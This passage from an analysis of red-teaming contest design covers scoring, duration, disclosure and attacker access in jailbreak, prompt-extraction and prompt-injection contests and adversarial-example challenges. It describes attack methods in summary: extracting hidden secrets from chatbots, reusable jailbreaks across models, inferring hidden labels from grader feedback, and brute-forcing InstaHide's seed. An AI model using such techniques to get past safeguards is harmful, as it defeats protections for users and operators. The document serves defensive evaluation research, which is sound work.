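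This model suits break-it challenges better than Moldovanu and Sela's because it includes uncertainty about whether a break exists. It also assumes that the organizer needs only one break, which is true when testing a claim that a defense is unbreakable. Its assumption that all contestants are equally able is much less realistic, since an expert may learn little from hearing that 200 beginners have failed. The argument also requires attackers to be trying related approaches, so that one person's failure suggests the others are less likely to succeed. Halac and colleagues note that if the approaches have nothing in common, the organizer should go back to announcing successes and giving the whole prize to the first.

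It may also be hard to keep successes secret for the whole contest, since attackers like to boast. Halac and colleagues say that their main results still hold if contestants can tell each other about their successes. Their model doesn't cover attackers who share the attack itself, and an equal split would give them a financial reason to do so.

### Points for difficult targets

Organizers of a contest with many targets can pay more for the difficult ones, without knowing in advance which those are, by lowering a target's value each time someone breaks it. A 2024 contest at SaTML, an academic conference on machine learning security, did this. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules and results.

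Teams first built defenses to stop a chatbot from revealing a six-character secret in its instructions. Then teams tried to extract the secrets from each other's defenses. They could practice freely on copies that held random secrets, but the organizers counted every chat in the scored round. A team's score for breaking a defense was

(1,050 − 50 × chats used + early bonus) × 0.85ⁿ

where *n* is the number of teams that had broken it. The bonus was 200 points for the first team, 100 for the second and 50 for the third.

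Debenedetti and colleagues give the example of a defense that two teams break. The first team uses three chats and has 1,050 − 150 + 200 = 1,100 points before the adjustment. The second uses five and has 900. The adjustment multiplies both scores by 0.85², leaving about 795 and 650. If eight more teams break the same defense, the first team's score falls to about 217. A team therefore gained most from breaking defenses that no other team broke, and it lost points if it helped a rival break the same one. Speed mattered much less. In the opening days, the organizers also narrowed the gap in the early bonus between first and second place so that teams in inconvenient time zones would not be disadvantaged. A team that came second by seven hours near the start could get a bonus of more than 180 points instead of 100.

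The organizers accepted 44 defenses after rejecting others that made the chatbot less useful. Attackers broke all 44 at least once. Of the 163 registered teams, 35 extracted a secret. Attacks succeeded in about 4% of the 137,063 recorded chats. Two of the three winning defense teams, Hestia and WreckTheLine, also won prizes for attacking.

The penalty for each chat led some teams to find ways to confirm a secret from the chatbot's behavior without using up scored attempts. This may have made their attacks look more efficient than they were. Debenedetti and colleagues also acknowledge that they changed the rules several times during the contest, which is a risk with any formula this complicated.

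Microsoft used a similar formula in LLMail-Inject, a contest that began in December 2024. Participants sent a message to a simulated email assistant and tried to make it take an action that its user hadn't requested. Each of the 40 levels had a different combination of task, defense and language model. The first team to solve a level started with 40,000 points. Each later team started with 5% less than the one before, down to a minimum of 30,000, and every solution reduced all the scores for that level by 15%.

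If only one team solved a level, it got 40,000 × 0.85 = 34,000 points. If ten teams solved it, the first got 40,000 × 0.85¹⁰, or about 7,900, and the tenth got about 5,900. Being first rather than tenth was worth about 2,000 points, while being the only team to solve the level was worth about 26,000 more than being first of ten. Apart from the extra points for solving a level early, time counted only when teams tied for one of the top four places, and then the team with the earlier average solution time won.

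In both contests, these points only determined a ranking, and the cash went to the top teams. Microsoft paid $4,000, $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000. A team in 20th place that solved a very difficult level on the last day got many points but no money. The scores therefore gave only the leading teams a financial reason to attempt difficult targets.

### A prize that rivals can take over

The human contest that Nasr and colleagues ran gave people a different reason to keep working after the first break. They offered $200 on each challenge for the shortest successful attack, and anyone who found a shorter one took the prize from its holder. Each successful attack scored 5,000 minus the number of tokens it used, where tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads.

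Suppose Ana succeeds with 300 tokens and scores 4,700. She holds the $200 prize until Ben succeeds with 120 tokens and scores 4,880. Ana now has a reason to try again, and Ben has a reason to keep improving his attack until the contest closes. A $200 prize for the first break would have ended the competition with Ana's attack.

This prize rewards shorter attacks, which aren't necessarily more dangerous. Nasr and colleagues wanted to encourage new ideas, and an attacker who has to cut 180 tokens may well find one, but may also just delete words. The same rule could reward something more closely related to harm, such as the number of different requests on which the attack works. The take-over prizes were small compared with the ranked prizes, which totaled $14,600 and ranged from $250 for seventh place to $8,000, more than half the total, for first.

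### When nearly every attack counts

Gray Swan, a company that runs contests in attacking AI models, used almost all of these rules together in spring 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results. Attackers tried to make AI agents built on 22 language models break their own policies, for example by revealing another patient's medical records. The organizers introduced 44 such target behaviors in four weekly waves. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded.

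The contest rules, in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, divided $171,800 as follows:

- $86,000 for those who broke the most combinations of model and behavior, in rankings that paid up to 100 people;
- $45,000 in pools shared equally among all breaks;
- $25,800 in bounties of $300, each for the first person to break every behavior in a wave on one model;
- $10,000 for finding harmless requests that the agents wrongly refused;
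- $5,000 for newcomers, at $100 each for the first 50 to succeed.

In the rules' example, a $15,000 pool covers 3,000 breaks, so each is worth $5. An attacker who breaks all nine behaviors of a wave on one model gets $45 from the pool, plus $300 for being the first to do so, which is almost seven times as much. Someone who comes second still gets the $45 and moves up the ranking, so they have some reason to continue, but a much smaller one. Gray Swan counted only the first 15,000 breaks, so each was worth at least $1.

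A break was distinct if it involved a new combination of attacker, model and behavior. This rule rewarded coverage much more than novelty. An attacker earned nothing extra for a second method of getting the same behavior from the same model, but could earn money repeatedly by using one method on different models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a single reusable attack that worked on between 33% and 58% of behaviors on each of five models. Across 44 behaviors, that comes to nearly 100 payable breaks.

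The ranking also came to depend on speed. *Agent Red-Teaming*, Croft's article on Gray Swan's site, profiles an entrant who tied for first with 924 breaks but placed fourth because the others had been faster. The contest had 44 behaviors and 22 models, one of which the organizers added late. Since 924 is 44 times 21, at least four people had probably achieved every break available, and only speed could separate them. Another entrant told followers that the contest was a race and that the winning prompts were good enough to work but not best practice.

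This is acceptable in a contest meant to collect many attacks. Gray Swan and its partners turned the entries into a benchmark, for which 60,000 quick attacks are useful. An organizer who wants to find the most serious thing that can go wrong needs a rule that pays for severity, which usually requires human judges. Gray Swan tried this on a small scale at the hacker conference DEF CON 33, with four $250 prizes for the attacks that most impressed a panel, rather than for the fastest. Judges can recognize an original attack that a formula would miss, but entrants can't predict what such an attack will earn, so the prize gives them less reason to spend weeks on one.

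The result on secrecy applies less to contests like these, because entrants have little reason to doubt that a break exists. Attackers broke all 22 models in Gray Swan's contest and all 44 defenses at SaTML. CAISI, a US government center that tests AI models, reports at least one successful attack on each of 13 models in a later Gray Swan contest with more than 400 participants. Halac and colleagues say that when entrants don't doubt that a break exists, hiding successes gains nothing, and an organizer who wants a single break should announce the first one and give it the whole prize.

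Attackers may reasonably doubt that they can break a defense such as the final version of Anthropic's classifiers, against which bounty participants found only one serious attack. The remaining attackers might have quit if a public scoreboard had shown zero successes week after week. For a target like that, the organizer has good reason to hide the count and promise a share of the prize to everyone who succeeds.

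## How long should a challenge run, and when should breaks be published?

A challenge that stays open for a year can get less scrutiny than one that closes after a week. Anthropic's public demo lasted seven days and drew about 3,700 hours of attack. Five people who each spent two hours a week on a standing bounty would put in only 520 hours a year. An organizer should therefore decide how many hours of skilled attack a defense needs before deciding how many weeks to allow.

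### How many hours are enough?

The simplest model assumes that attackers are equally likely to find a break in any hour they work, however long they have already searched. If a break takes *m* hours on average, the chance of seeing at least one in *T* hours is

1 − e^(−*T*/*m*)

where e is about 2.718. Take a defense that needs 1,000 hours on average. Attacking it for 1,000 hours gives only a 63% chance of a break, because some searches run much longer than the average. After 2,000 hours the chance is 86%, and it takes about 3,000 to reach 95%. Twenty people working ten hours a week would need 15 weeks for that. The three-to-one ratio holds whatever the average is.

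By the same arithmetic, when a defense survives a challenge, the result gives only a probable minimum for the average time needed to break it. Participants in Anthropic's bounty spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version of its classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. If such a jailbreak took them 580 hours on average, the classifiers would have had only a 5% chance of surviving all 1,736 hours. The true average is therefore probably higher, but it could be 1,000 hours or 100,000. The estimate applies only to people like those participants.

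The hours needed can change quickly. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares two models released six months apart. For certain malicious requests, the later model took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives what seem to be the underlying times, ten minutes and seven hours. If those were averages, half an hour of expert attack would have been enough to test the first model, but the second would have needed 21 hours.

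Comparing two defenses takes more work than breaking one. Cunningham and colleagues counted attacks that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, and divided by the number of queries because some systems had been attacked more than others. Participants found 13 such attacks on the older classifiers in 695,000 queries and two on a redesigned version in 226,000, about half the rate. But if the two systems had been equally hard to break, the redesigned one would still have done this well or better by chance about a quarter of the time.

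### Where the model goes wrong

Jonsson and Olovsson, in *Security intrusion process*, found some support for a constant rate of successful attacks in data from experiments on breaking into computer systems. They divide an attacker's work into three phases. In the first, attackers are learning the system and rarely succeed. In the second, they try standard attacks, and the times between successes seem to fit a constant rate. In the third, they have run out of standard attacks and have to invent new ones, and successes become rare again. A challenge against a strong defense probably spends most of its time in the third phase, where the constant-rate model has the least support.

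*A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (2014) reports that the constant-rate model fits real intrusions worse than some alternatives. A Pareto distribution, which allows for more very long waits, was a better fit for the time to the first intrusion. If defenses behave the same way, a long run without a break is weaker evidence that no break exists than it would be under a constant rate.

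Learning time matters most when the work is spread over many people. Suppose everyone needs 20 hours to understand a defense before they can break it. If 100 people work 30 hours each, only 1,000 of their 3,000 hours come after this learning period, which lowers the chance of a break from 95% to 63%. If 20 people work 150 hours each, 2,600 hours remain after learning and the chance is 93%. All four breaks in Anthropic's demo came in the last two days, which also suggests a learning period, since this would happen less than 1% of the time if breaks came at a constant rate.

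Shared ideas have the opposite effect and favor having more people. If those 20 attackers have all read the same papers and try the same things in the same order, their 3,000 hours may achieve little more than one person's 150, which would give a 14% chance of a break.

Attackers may also give up together. Halac and colleagues' model predicts this when everyone can see that nobody has succeeded. If most entrants quit in the second week, keeping the challenge open for three months adds very few hours of attack effort. An organizer who tracks those hours during the challenge can notice the drop and raise the prize or invite new people.

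### Fixed windows and open-ended bounties

Most jailbreak bounties and image contests have closed on a fixed date, though some have changed the date or carried on in another form.

| Challenge | Open to attack | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public demo | February 3 to 10, 2025 | 7 days |
| OpenAI's bounty on GPT-5.5 | April 28 to July 27, 2026 | 90 days |
| MNIST Challenge, secret weights | June 28 to October 15, 2017 | 109 days |
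| Adversarial Vision Challenge | June 25 to November 1, 2018 | 129 days |
| MNIST Challenge, public weights | November 6, 2017 to May 3, 2022 | 4.5 years |

A fixed window concentrates effort and lets people plan, but it doesn't necessarily give everyone the same amount of time. According to *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), OpenAI accepted applications until June 22. Anyone who applied that day had at most five weeks to test, based on the testing dates in heise's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*.

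The closing date can also decide the result. *MNIST Challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) invited attacks on a network that reads handwritten digits and had been trained to resist small changes to its input. The organizers planned to keep the network's weights secret for about two months, but in September they extended the contest to October 15 because interest had grown. The best attack, which reduced the network's accuracy to 92.76%, arrived on September 25, during the extension.

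Madry and colleagues then released the weights and opened a new leaderboard with no end date. Their best attack had cut accuracy to 89.62%. Outside researchers lowered it to 88.06% by February 2019 and 88.00% by August 2021, so the last two and a half years of entries fooled the network on only six more images out of 10,000. That slow decline is better evidence of a robust defense than a two-month contest could provide, because new attack methods had time to appear.

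Open-ended bounties have the same advantage, but their targets tend to change. After its fixed-term bounty on Claude 3.7 Sonnet ended on May 18, 2025, Anthropic moved the participants to a new program on Claude Opus 4. OpenAI (2026) turned its GPT-5.5 bounty into a continuing private program in July 2026. Both programs can run for years without participants attacking any one model for that long.

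A sensible closing rule would combine attacker hours and dates. For example, an organizer could promise to keep a defense open for at least three months and until attackers have logged 3,000 hours, with a final cutoff after a year. If attackers haven't logged 3,000 hours by the cutoff, the organizer should report the defense as under-tested.

### Scoring a defense by how long it survives

The WhibOx contests base scores on how long a program survives attack. They test white-box cryptography, which is meant to hide a secret key inside a program that attackers can read in full. WhibOx's *CHES 2017 Capture the Flag Challenge* describes the first contest, which ran from May 15 to September 24, 2017. Designers posted programs with hidden keys, and attackers tried to extract the keys.

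A design earned one point after its first day unbroken, two more after the second, three more after the third, and so on. After *n* days it had

1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2

points. The winning design lasted 28 days, and 28 × 29 / 2 = 406, which matches its published score. The next two designs lasted 12 and 11 days and scored 78 and 66, which also fit.

Under the WhibOx rules, an attacker who broke a design received its current score, and the design's score then began to fall back to zero. The first person to break a design that had survived for 20 days received 210 points. The score fell by one point immediately, by 20 more after a day and by another 19 after two days, so someone who broke the design two days after the first break received 170. A first break after 40 days was worth 820 points, nearly four times as much as one after 20 days.

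The contest ranked designers by the highest score any of their designs reached, and attackers by their best single break. This drew attackers toward the oldest surviving designs, since an ignored design gained points each day. That is useful in a contest with 94 entries, where some could otherwise be overlooked. Attackers eventually broke all 94, most of them in less than a day. Designers also had a reason to post early, because a design posted at the August 31 deadline had time to collect only 276 points.

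This scoring can reward attackers for waiting. Someone who has the key to a 20-day-old design can submit it now for 210 points or wait a week for 378. If a rival breaks the design in the meantime, the design's score falls by only one point in the first 24 hours, so the person who waited can still collect nearly all the points, though they risk finishing just behind the rival. Survival times may therefore overstate how long a design resisted attack. They also count days without accounting for how many hours anyone spent on the design.

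A designer could also exploit the rules by letting a design's score grow and then breaking it from a second account. The 2024 WhibOx rules forbid this. That year the same two teams took first and second place among both designers and attackers, and judging by the scores, each broke the other's best design.

Other editions show how much scores depend on the details of the scoring rules. In 2019, WhibOx gave points faster to more efficient programs, so the scores no longer measured resistance alone. The winning design had lasted 51 days when the contest closed, and no attacker's score was high enough to include a break of it, so 51 days is a minimum survival time. In the 2021 contest, which used digital signatures instead of encryption, no design lasted more than two days. The WhibOx scoreboard credits one team with 92 breaks, the most of any leading team, but that team finished third because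 its best single break earned so few points.

A survival rule can also be a simple threshold. The 2018 proposal on unrestricted adversarial examples would have rewarded a defense for lasting 90 days.

### Should the defense stay frozen?

Anthropic left its classifiers unchanged during the demo so that participants could search for jailbreaks in one version. It pointed out that in normal use it could investigate people who repeatedly set off the classifiers, and update the defense when it found a weakness. Organizers can measure how hard one version is to break by freezing the target. If they allow patches during the challenge, they instead measure how well the defender notices and repairs breaks, which matters more to the users of a live product.

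Patching makes the total hours of attack misleading, however. Suppose attackers spend 3,000 hours on a defense that the organizer replaces every 500 hours, and each version takes 1,000 hours to break on average. The chance that someone breaks at least one of the six versions is still 95%. But the final version, which the organizer will use, has been attacked for only 500 hours, which gives a 39% chance of a break. Some of the earlier work carries over if the patches are small, but it is hard to know how much.

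The Adversarial Vision Challenge tested attacks against the five best defenses, kept those five fixed for two weeks, and then chose a new five from the latest entries, according to AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Untargeted Attack Track)*. This gave attackers time to study a target and let defenders respond to the attacks that had beaten them.

Organizers who change a target should protect participants who are partway through an attack. When OpenAI added GPT-5.6 to its bounty in July 2026, it kept GPT-5.5 open until the date it had announced and offered the same reward for both.

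Attackers may also want proof that a supposedly frozen target stayed the same. Madry and colleagues published a digital fingerprint of their secret model file during the contest and released the file afterward, so anyone could check that the two matched. A company that won't release its model could let an outside auditor make the same check.

### When should a break be made public?

An organizer can announce that someone has broken a defense without revealing how. WhibOx marked a design as broken as soon as a key passed the check, and never required attackers to explain their methods. Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir find in *Designing Dynamic Contests* that news of a rival's progress reduces doubt about whether a task is possible but can discourage those who are behind. Publishing the method also affects what people try next.

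If the organizer publishes methods immediately, other attackers can improve on them but may stop looking for different weaknesses. Attackers also have a reason to hide a promising partial attack until they finish it. Publishing in batches, say every two weeks, leaves some time for independent work. Publishing only at the end keeps attackers' work independent throughout, but nobody can build on anyone else's attack before the contest closes. The 2018 vision contest took this approach to code. AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)* says that participants had to release their code as open source to qualify for the final scoring.

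Some organizers never publish breaks. OpenAI's biological-safety bounties require confidentiality agreements that cover every prompt, answer and finding. Organizers have good reason to withhold a working jailbreak for dangerous biology, but that reason doesn't extend to the number of people who tried, the hours they spent or whether any of them succeeded.

### An experiment on early disclosure

The best evidence on timing comes from a software contest. *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2015) recruited 733 people from TopCoder, a programming-contest platform, to write a program that analyzes genetic sequences. It randomly divided the participants into three groups of about 244 with similar skill ratings. Each group had two weeks and $2,000 in prizes, and participants could see all the scores in their own group.

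In the first group, people kept their code private until the end. In the second, the whole group could see every submission immediately. The third group worked privately for a week, and then all its code became visible.

| | Private until the end | Private for one week | Visible immediately |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
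| Best score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

Immediate disclosure reduced participation and cut the number of approaches by 30%, but it produced the best program. Active participants also reported working fewer hours, an average of 10.0 compared with 14.1 under secrecy, which implies totals of roughly 330 and 650 hours.

Boudreau and Lakhani ran each version only once, and they warn that the better result from early disclosure may not hold elsewhere. The immediate-disclosure version also gave half the prize money to people whose code the winners said they had used, so the top weekly prize for a finished program was $250 instead of $500. Some people may have stayed away because of the smaller prize rather than the loss of secrecy.

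The result applies best to challenges that score attacks on a scale, such as the MNIST leaderboard, where researchers can keep improving a known method. It applies less well when a break is all or nothing, because a partial attack may give others little to build on. Losing 30% of the approaches matters more to an organizer who wants to find many different weaknesses than to one who wants a single excellent program. Publishing the genetics code also put no live system at risk, but a published jailbreak can do harm until the defender fixes the problem.

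For a research defense that protects nothing valuable, sharing code partway through looks promising. The group that shared its code after a week tried nearly as many approaches as the private group, and its best score was better. A challenge could keep attack methods private for the first half, then publish them together and leave the defense unchanged for the second half so that everyone can build on the published attacks. If the defense protects a live product, the organizer should send each break to the defender immediately and publish the method only after a fix is in place.

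## What should attackers be allowed to see?

Almost any defense, even a bad one, lasts longer when the organizer hides information about it from attackers. If attackers spend most of a contest finding out what they are attacking, the organizer learns little about whether the defense works.

### What an organizer can withhold

| Withheld | Effect on the attacker |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Can't calculate directly which change to an input would help, so has to attack a similar model or send many queries |
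| Defense code | Has to work out what the defense does before attacking it |
| Training data | Finds it harder to build a similar model to practice on |
| Random seeds | Can't reproduce the random choices made by the training program or the defense, even with the code |
| Test set | Needs an attack that works on inputs they haven't seen |
| Confidence scores | Sees only whether the answer changed, so can't tell a near miss from a complete failure |
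| Grader's feedback | Doesn't know whether an attack qualified, or how close it came |

Withholding the code can waste a lot of effort, because every entrant has to work out the same things. Suppose again that 100 people each spend 30 hours on a defense that takes an average of 1,000 hours of informed work to break. If withholding the code raises the time each person needs to understand the defense from 20 hours to 25, the chance of a break falls from 63% to 39%.

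Confidence scores let an attacker improve an attack gradually. If a classifier's confidence that a picture shows a dog falls from 99% to 90%, the attacker knows that the last change to the picture helped. If the classifier returns only the word "dog", the attacker can't tell whether a change helped until the answer changes.

Hiding the test set is usually good for a contest because attackers can't prepare an answer for each image in advance and defenders can't tune a model to those images. The final round of the 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge used 500 secret images that the organizers had not used in any earlier round.

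However, the grader's feedback can reveal hidden answers. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (Whitehill, 2017) showed this in a cancer-screening contest on Kaggle, a site for data science competitions. The contest reported a score based on the probability the contestant gave to each correct label. In a simplified version with yes-or-no labels, a contestant could enter a 50% probability of "yes" for every image except two, then enter 90% for one of those and 99% for the other. Each possible pair of correct labels produces a different score, so the score reveals both. By working through small batches of images this way, Whitehill reached a perfect score in the first stage and ranked fourth out of 848. Organizers can limit this leak by capping the number of submissions and using fresh images for the final ranking.

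### Are weights part of the design or the key?

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key, a small secret that users can change at any time. This is now called Kerckhoffs's principle. An army can replace a stolen key with a new one, but if its cipher machines rely on a secret design and a spy steals that design, the army has to replace every machine.

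Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that hiding a good design can make it harder to attack, since attackers first have to find out how it works. They object to relying on secrecy because hiding a flaw doesn't remove it, somebody may find it anyway, and the owner gets a false sense of security. They also cite Schneier's point that publishing code helps only if people study it and developers fix what they find. A prize can at least encourage people to study the code.

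To apply the principle to machine learning, an organizer has to decide what counts as the key. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) proposes that anything a defender keeps secret must be easy to replace if it leaks and impossible for an attacker to work out by querying the system. Random numbers that the model draws afresh for each answer meet both requirements. A single random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the real one.

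Unlike a cipher's key, a model's weights can be expensive to replace, and replacing them may not help much. Retraining a small image classifier is cheap, but retraining a large language model is very expensive. Changing a cipher's key makes the stolen key useless, but networks trained in the same way tend to make similar mistakes, so an image that fooled the old network may well fool the new one. An attacker can also learn a good deal about a hidden model by sending it queries. Hiding the weights does give some protection, but they are more like part of the design than like a key.

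Some defenses rely on a secret key. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) proposes one in which attackers may know the classifier and defense algorithms but not the key. A fair challenge for such a defense would publish the algorithms, hide the key, and let attackers try to work out the key from the system's outputs.

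### What secrecy hid in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 challenges

The contest that Madry and colleagues ran on handwritten digits shows how much difference secret weights make, because attackers faced the same network before and after its weights were released. The group ran a similar contest, *CIFAR10 Challenge* (2017), on a network that sorts small color photographs into ten classes. In both, the organizers published the architecture, the training code and a network trained in the same way as the secret one, but withheld the secret network's weights and random seed. Attackers emailed a file of altered images and got back the network's answer for every image, so they could see which alterations had worked.

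The table gives the secret network's accuracy under attack, so a lower number means a stronger attack. The "standard attack" is the organizers' own and changes an image in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the network's error.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attack, calculated on the public network | 97.79% | 63.39% |
| Best attack while the weights were secret | 92.76% | 63.39% |
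| Standard attack, calculated on the released weights | 92.52% | 47.04% |
| Best attack on the first day of the white-box leaderboard | 89.62% | 47.04% |
| Best later attack (MNIST to August 2021, CIFAR-10 to August 2018) | 88.00% | 44.71% |

Keeping the weights secret hid a large weakness in the CIFAR-10 network. From July 12 to December 10, 2017, no outsider's attack appeared on the leaderboard, and the best score was one the organizers had entered on the first day. Anyone who checked the leaderboard in early December could have concluded that the network was 63% accurate under attack. The organizers released the weights on December 10, and their standard attack cut its accuracy to 47% the same day.

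On MNIST, attackers could largely make up for not seeing the target network's weights. A week after the first entries, Florian Tramèr cut the target's accuracy to 93.54% using three networks, each trained independently in the same way as the target. The standard attack, using the real weights, lowered accuracy by only one percentage point more. Tramèr's approach would have been much harder if the organizers had also hidden the training method.

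On the first day of each white-box leaderboard, the number of misclassified images rose by a similar proportion, from 724 to 1,038 out of 10,000 on MNIST (43%) and from 3,661 to 5,296 on CIFAR-10 (45%). The similarity may be a coincidence. Both networks came from the same group, and outsiders had already improved on the organizers' attacks on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. An organizer shouldn't assume that adding 45% to the errors in a black-box contest will give the white-box result.

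Having a model's weights doesn't guarantee the strongest attack. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) describes a network whose training had made its gradients a poor guide to its weaknesses. Attacks calculated from the network's own weights did worse than attacks carried over from a different network. Organizers who publish weights should therefore still accept attacks developed on other models.

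### What the 2018 query rules excluded

In the 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, attack programs could query a model up to 1,000 times per image and received only its final answer each time. Brendel and colleagues withheld confidence scores and gradients because defenders can easily distort both, and because real systems such as autonomous cars don't reveal them.

An image in the contest had 64 × 64 pixels with three color values each, or 12,288 numbers. An attacker limited to 1,000 queries couldn't try changing each number separately. This limit protects defenses whose weaknesses take more than 1,000 queries to find, though it doesn't exclude any defense.

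The limit also kept the contest's computing time manageable. Testing 100 attacks against each of 100 models on 200 images, with 1,000 queries per image, takes two billion queries. At the maximum of 40 milliseconds per query, this would take one graphics processor 925 days. Brendel and colleagues designed a series of elimination rounds that cut this to 82 days at most.

The rules also required each model to be stateless, meaning that it evaluated every image without any record of earlier ones. The organizers wanted to stop models from memorizing original images and then recognizing the altered versions. But the rule also excludes a defense that detects a long run of nearly identical images and blocks the sender, which would be a sensible response to an attack that needs hundreds of queries. Companies that run chatbots can similarly watch for suspicious users, so a stateless contest may make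 their products look weaker than they are in normal use.

Each model also had to be deterministic, giving the same answer to the same image every time, which excluded defenses that add fresh random noise to each input. Brendel and colleagues mention noise as a simple way to stop most existing attacks. It would have been especially effective under a query limit, because an attacker with 1,000 queries who has to repeat each one ten times to average out the noise can test only 100 changes. Models could still use noise that stayed the same across queries, as one of the organizers' sample models did. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues consider fresh randomness a legitimate secret, so a defense that relies on it isn't necessarily cheating, but it needs a contest with different rules.

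The limit of 40 milliseconds per image excluded defenses that run many large models on each image. The organizers also counted a model's failure to classify a legitimate image as a successful attack, which penalized defenses that give no label when an image looks suspicious.

After the contest, Brendel and colleagues attacked the three winning defenses with full access to their weights. The defenses had improved substantially on the organizers' sample models under the contest's rules, but most of that improvement disappeared in the white-box test.

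### The InstaHide challenge

Some defenses are supposed to protect the training data itself. InstaHide, a method from 2020, encodes private images so that someone else can train a model on them without seeing the originals. A hospital could use it to share medical scans. The method blends several images and then randomly flips the signs of the pixel values.

Huang, Song and colleagues, who created InstaHide, invited people to break it in *InstaHide Challenge* (2020). They published 5,000 encoded images made from 100 private ones, with each encoding blending two private images and four from a public collection. They also released labels showing how much each private image contributed to a blend, and the program that generated the data. They withheld the private images, the exact public images used and the random seed.

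Carlini (2020) writes in *InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize, 2nd Place* that a group of researchers solved the challenge the week after its release. They sent the organizers a first solution on November 8, 2020, 20 days after the organizers added the labels.

*Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* (Carlini, Deng and colleagues, 2020) describes the group's attacks. The main attack works against the method itself. The researchers ignored the signs, which made the random flipping irrelevant. They trained a neural network to recognize when two encodings contained the same private image, grouped the encodings accordingly, and reconstructed one image from each group. Training the network took about ten hours, and the attack on the challenge data then took less than an hour. The reconstructed images scored 0.79 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, or 0.90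 with an extra processing step.

Another attack recovered the random seed. The organizers' program used a standard random number generator that was never intended for security and had only about 4.3 billion possible seeds. Carlini and colleagues could check each seed in about a tenth of a millisecond, so trying them all took 120 hours of processor time, or a little over an hour on 100 processors. Carlini puts the cost at about $4. With the seed, they could reverse the sign flips exactly, and their reconstructions scored 0.98.

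A seed is reasonable to hide because it is easy to replace, but it must also be hard to work out, and attackers could work out InstaHide's. A more secure random number generator could fix that, but the main attack would still work because it never needed the seed.

Hiding the exact public images kept Carlini and colleagues from using another of their attacks in the challenge, even though they considered an attacker with those images to be within InstaHide's threat model. This attack recovers a private image from a single encoding, but it requires the public images. When they tried it on 100 encodings of their own, each a blend of one private and three public images, it identified all three public images 69% of the time. Releasing fewer encodings of each image was supposed to make InstaHide safer, but this attack needs only one. An organizer should give participants everything that the threat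 model allows a real attacker to have, or the contest will leave out attacks that the defense claims to withstand.

Publishing the method also let other people continue the work. *A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation* shows that InstaHide's users could easily defeat the attack by Carlini and colleagues by applying data augmentation, a common technique that makes varied copies of training images. It then describes a new attack that breaks InstaHide even with data augmentation.

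### When is limited access justified?

Publishing everything is sometimes dangerous. Anthropic's classifiers guard a chatbot that people can reach only through a service the company controls. If Anthropic released the chatbot's weights, people could run it without the classifiers and get dangerous answers without breaking the defense. Releasing only the classifiers' weights would be less risky, but attackers could use them to search for a jailbreak in private and then try it on the live product. The company couldn't take back either set of weights after releasing it.

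Limited access also makes it easier to measure how much work attackers do. Anthropic could estimate hours from its logs because participants had to send their queries through its system. People who download a model can attack it on their own computers, and the organizer may never hear about their failed attempts.

A black-box contest tests whether outsiders can break a product through its normal interface. That may be what the company needs to know, but it is a narrower question than whether the defense is robust, and the CIFAR-10 results show how much the two answers can differ. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues add that even when attackers lack the weights, it isn't reasonable to assume that the algorithm will stay secret. The organizer of a black-box contest should therefore still publish a description of how the defense works. This saves participants from rediscovering it and can expose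 a defense that relies on secrecy.

A company can also test its defense method on something harmless. The defenses in the 2024 SaTML contest protected a six-character secret that had no value outside the contest. A company could train a filter to block a harmless topic and publish the filter's weights and code. A break would reveal a possible weakness in the method without helping anyone make a weapon. If nobody broke it, the company would still have to test the real filter, since blocking dangerous chemistry may be harder than blocking the substitute topic.

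The organizer can release information in stages, as Madry and colleagues did with their weights. A longer schedule could begin with a written description and a limited number of queries, add confidence scores and more queries after a month, and end with the weights. If the defense stays the same throughout, comparing results between stages gives some idea of how much the secrecy protected it, though attackers will also have had more time to learn.

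Attackers may hold back a partial attack until the next stage makes it easier to finish. The organizer can discourage this by paying more for early breaks, for example $20,000 for a break that uses only queries and $10,000 for one that needs the weights. Committing to the release dates in advance also helps, because otherwise a company whose defense has done well in the black-box stage will be tempted to stop there.

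When weights are too dangerous to publish, the organizer can give different people different levels of access. CyberScoop reports that, for tests of protections against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) prototypes of safeguards, versions of the models without guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to OpenAI's safety monitoring models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) similarly describes giving US and British government teams access to its systems at various stages of development. UK AISI says its work with the two companies required this kind of in-depth access, including details of the safeguards.

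Trusted testers can look for weaknesses that a public contest would miss, but there are few of them, and outsiders can't repeat their work. A company could offer a public bounty for attacks through the normal interface and also let a smaller, vetted group see the weights. It should report the two sets of results separately and state what each group could see.

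## What counts as breaking a defense?

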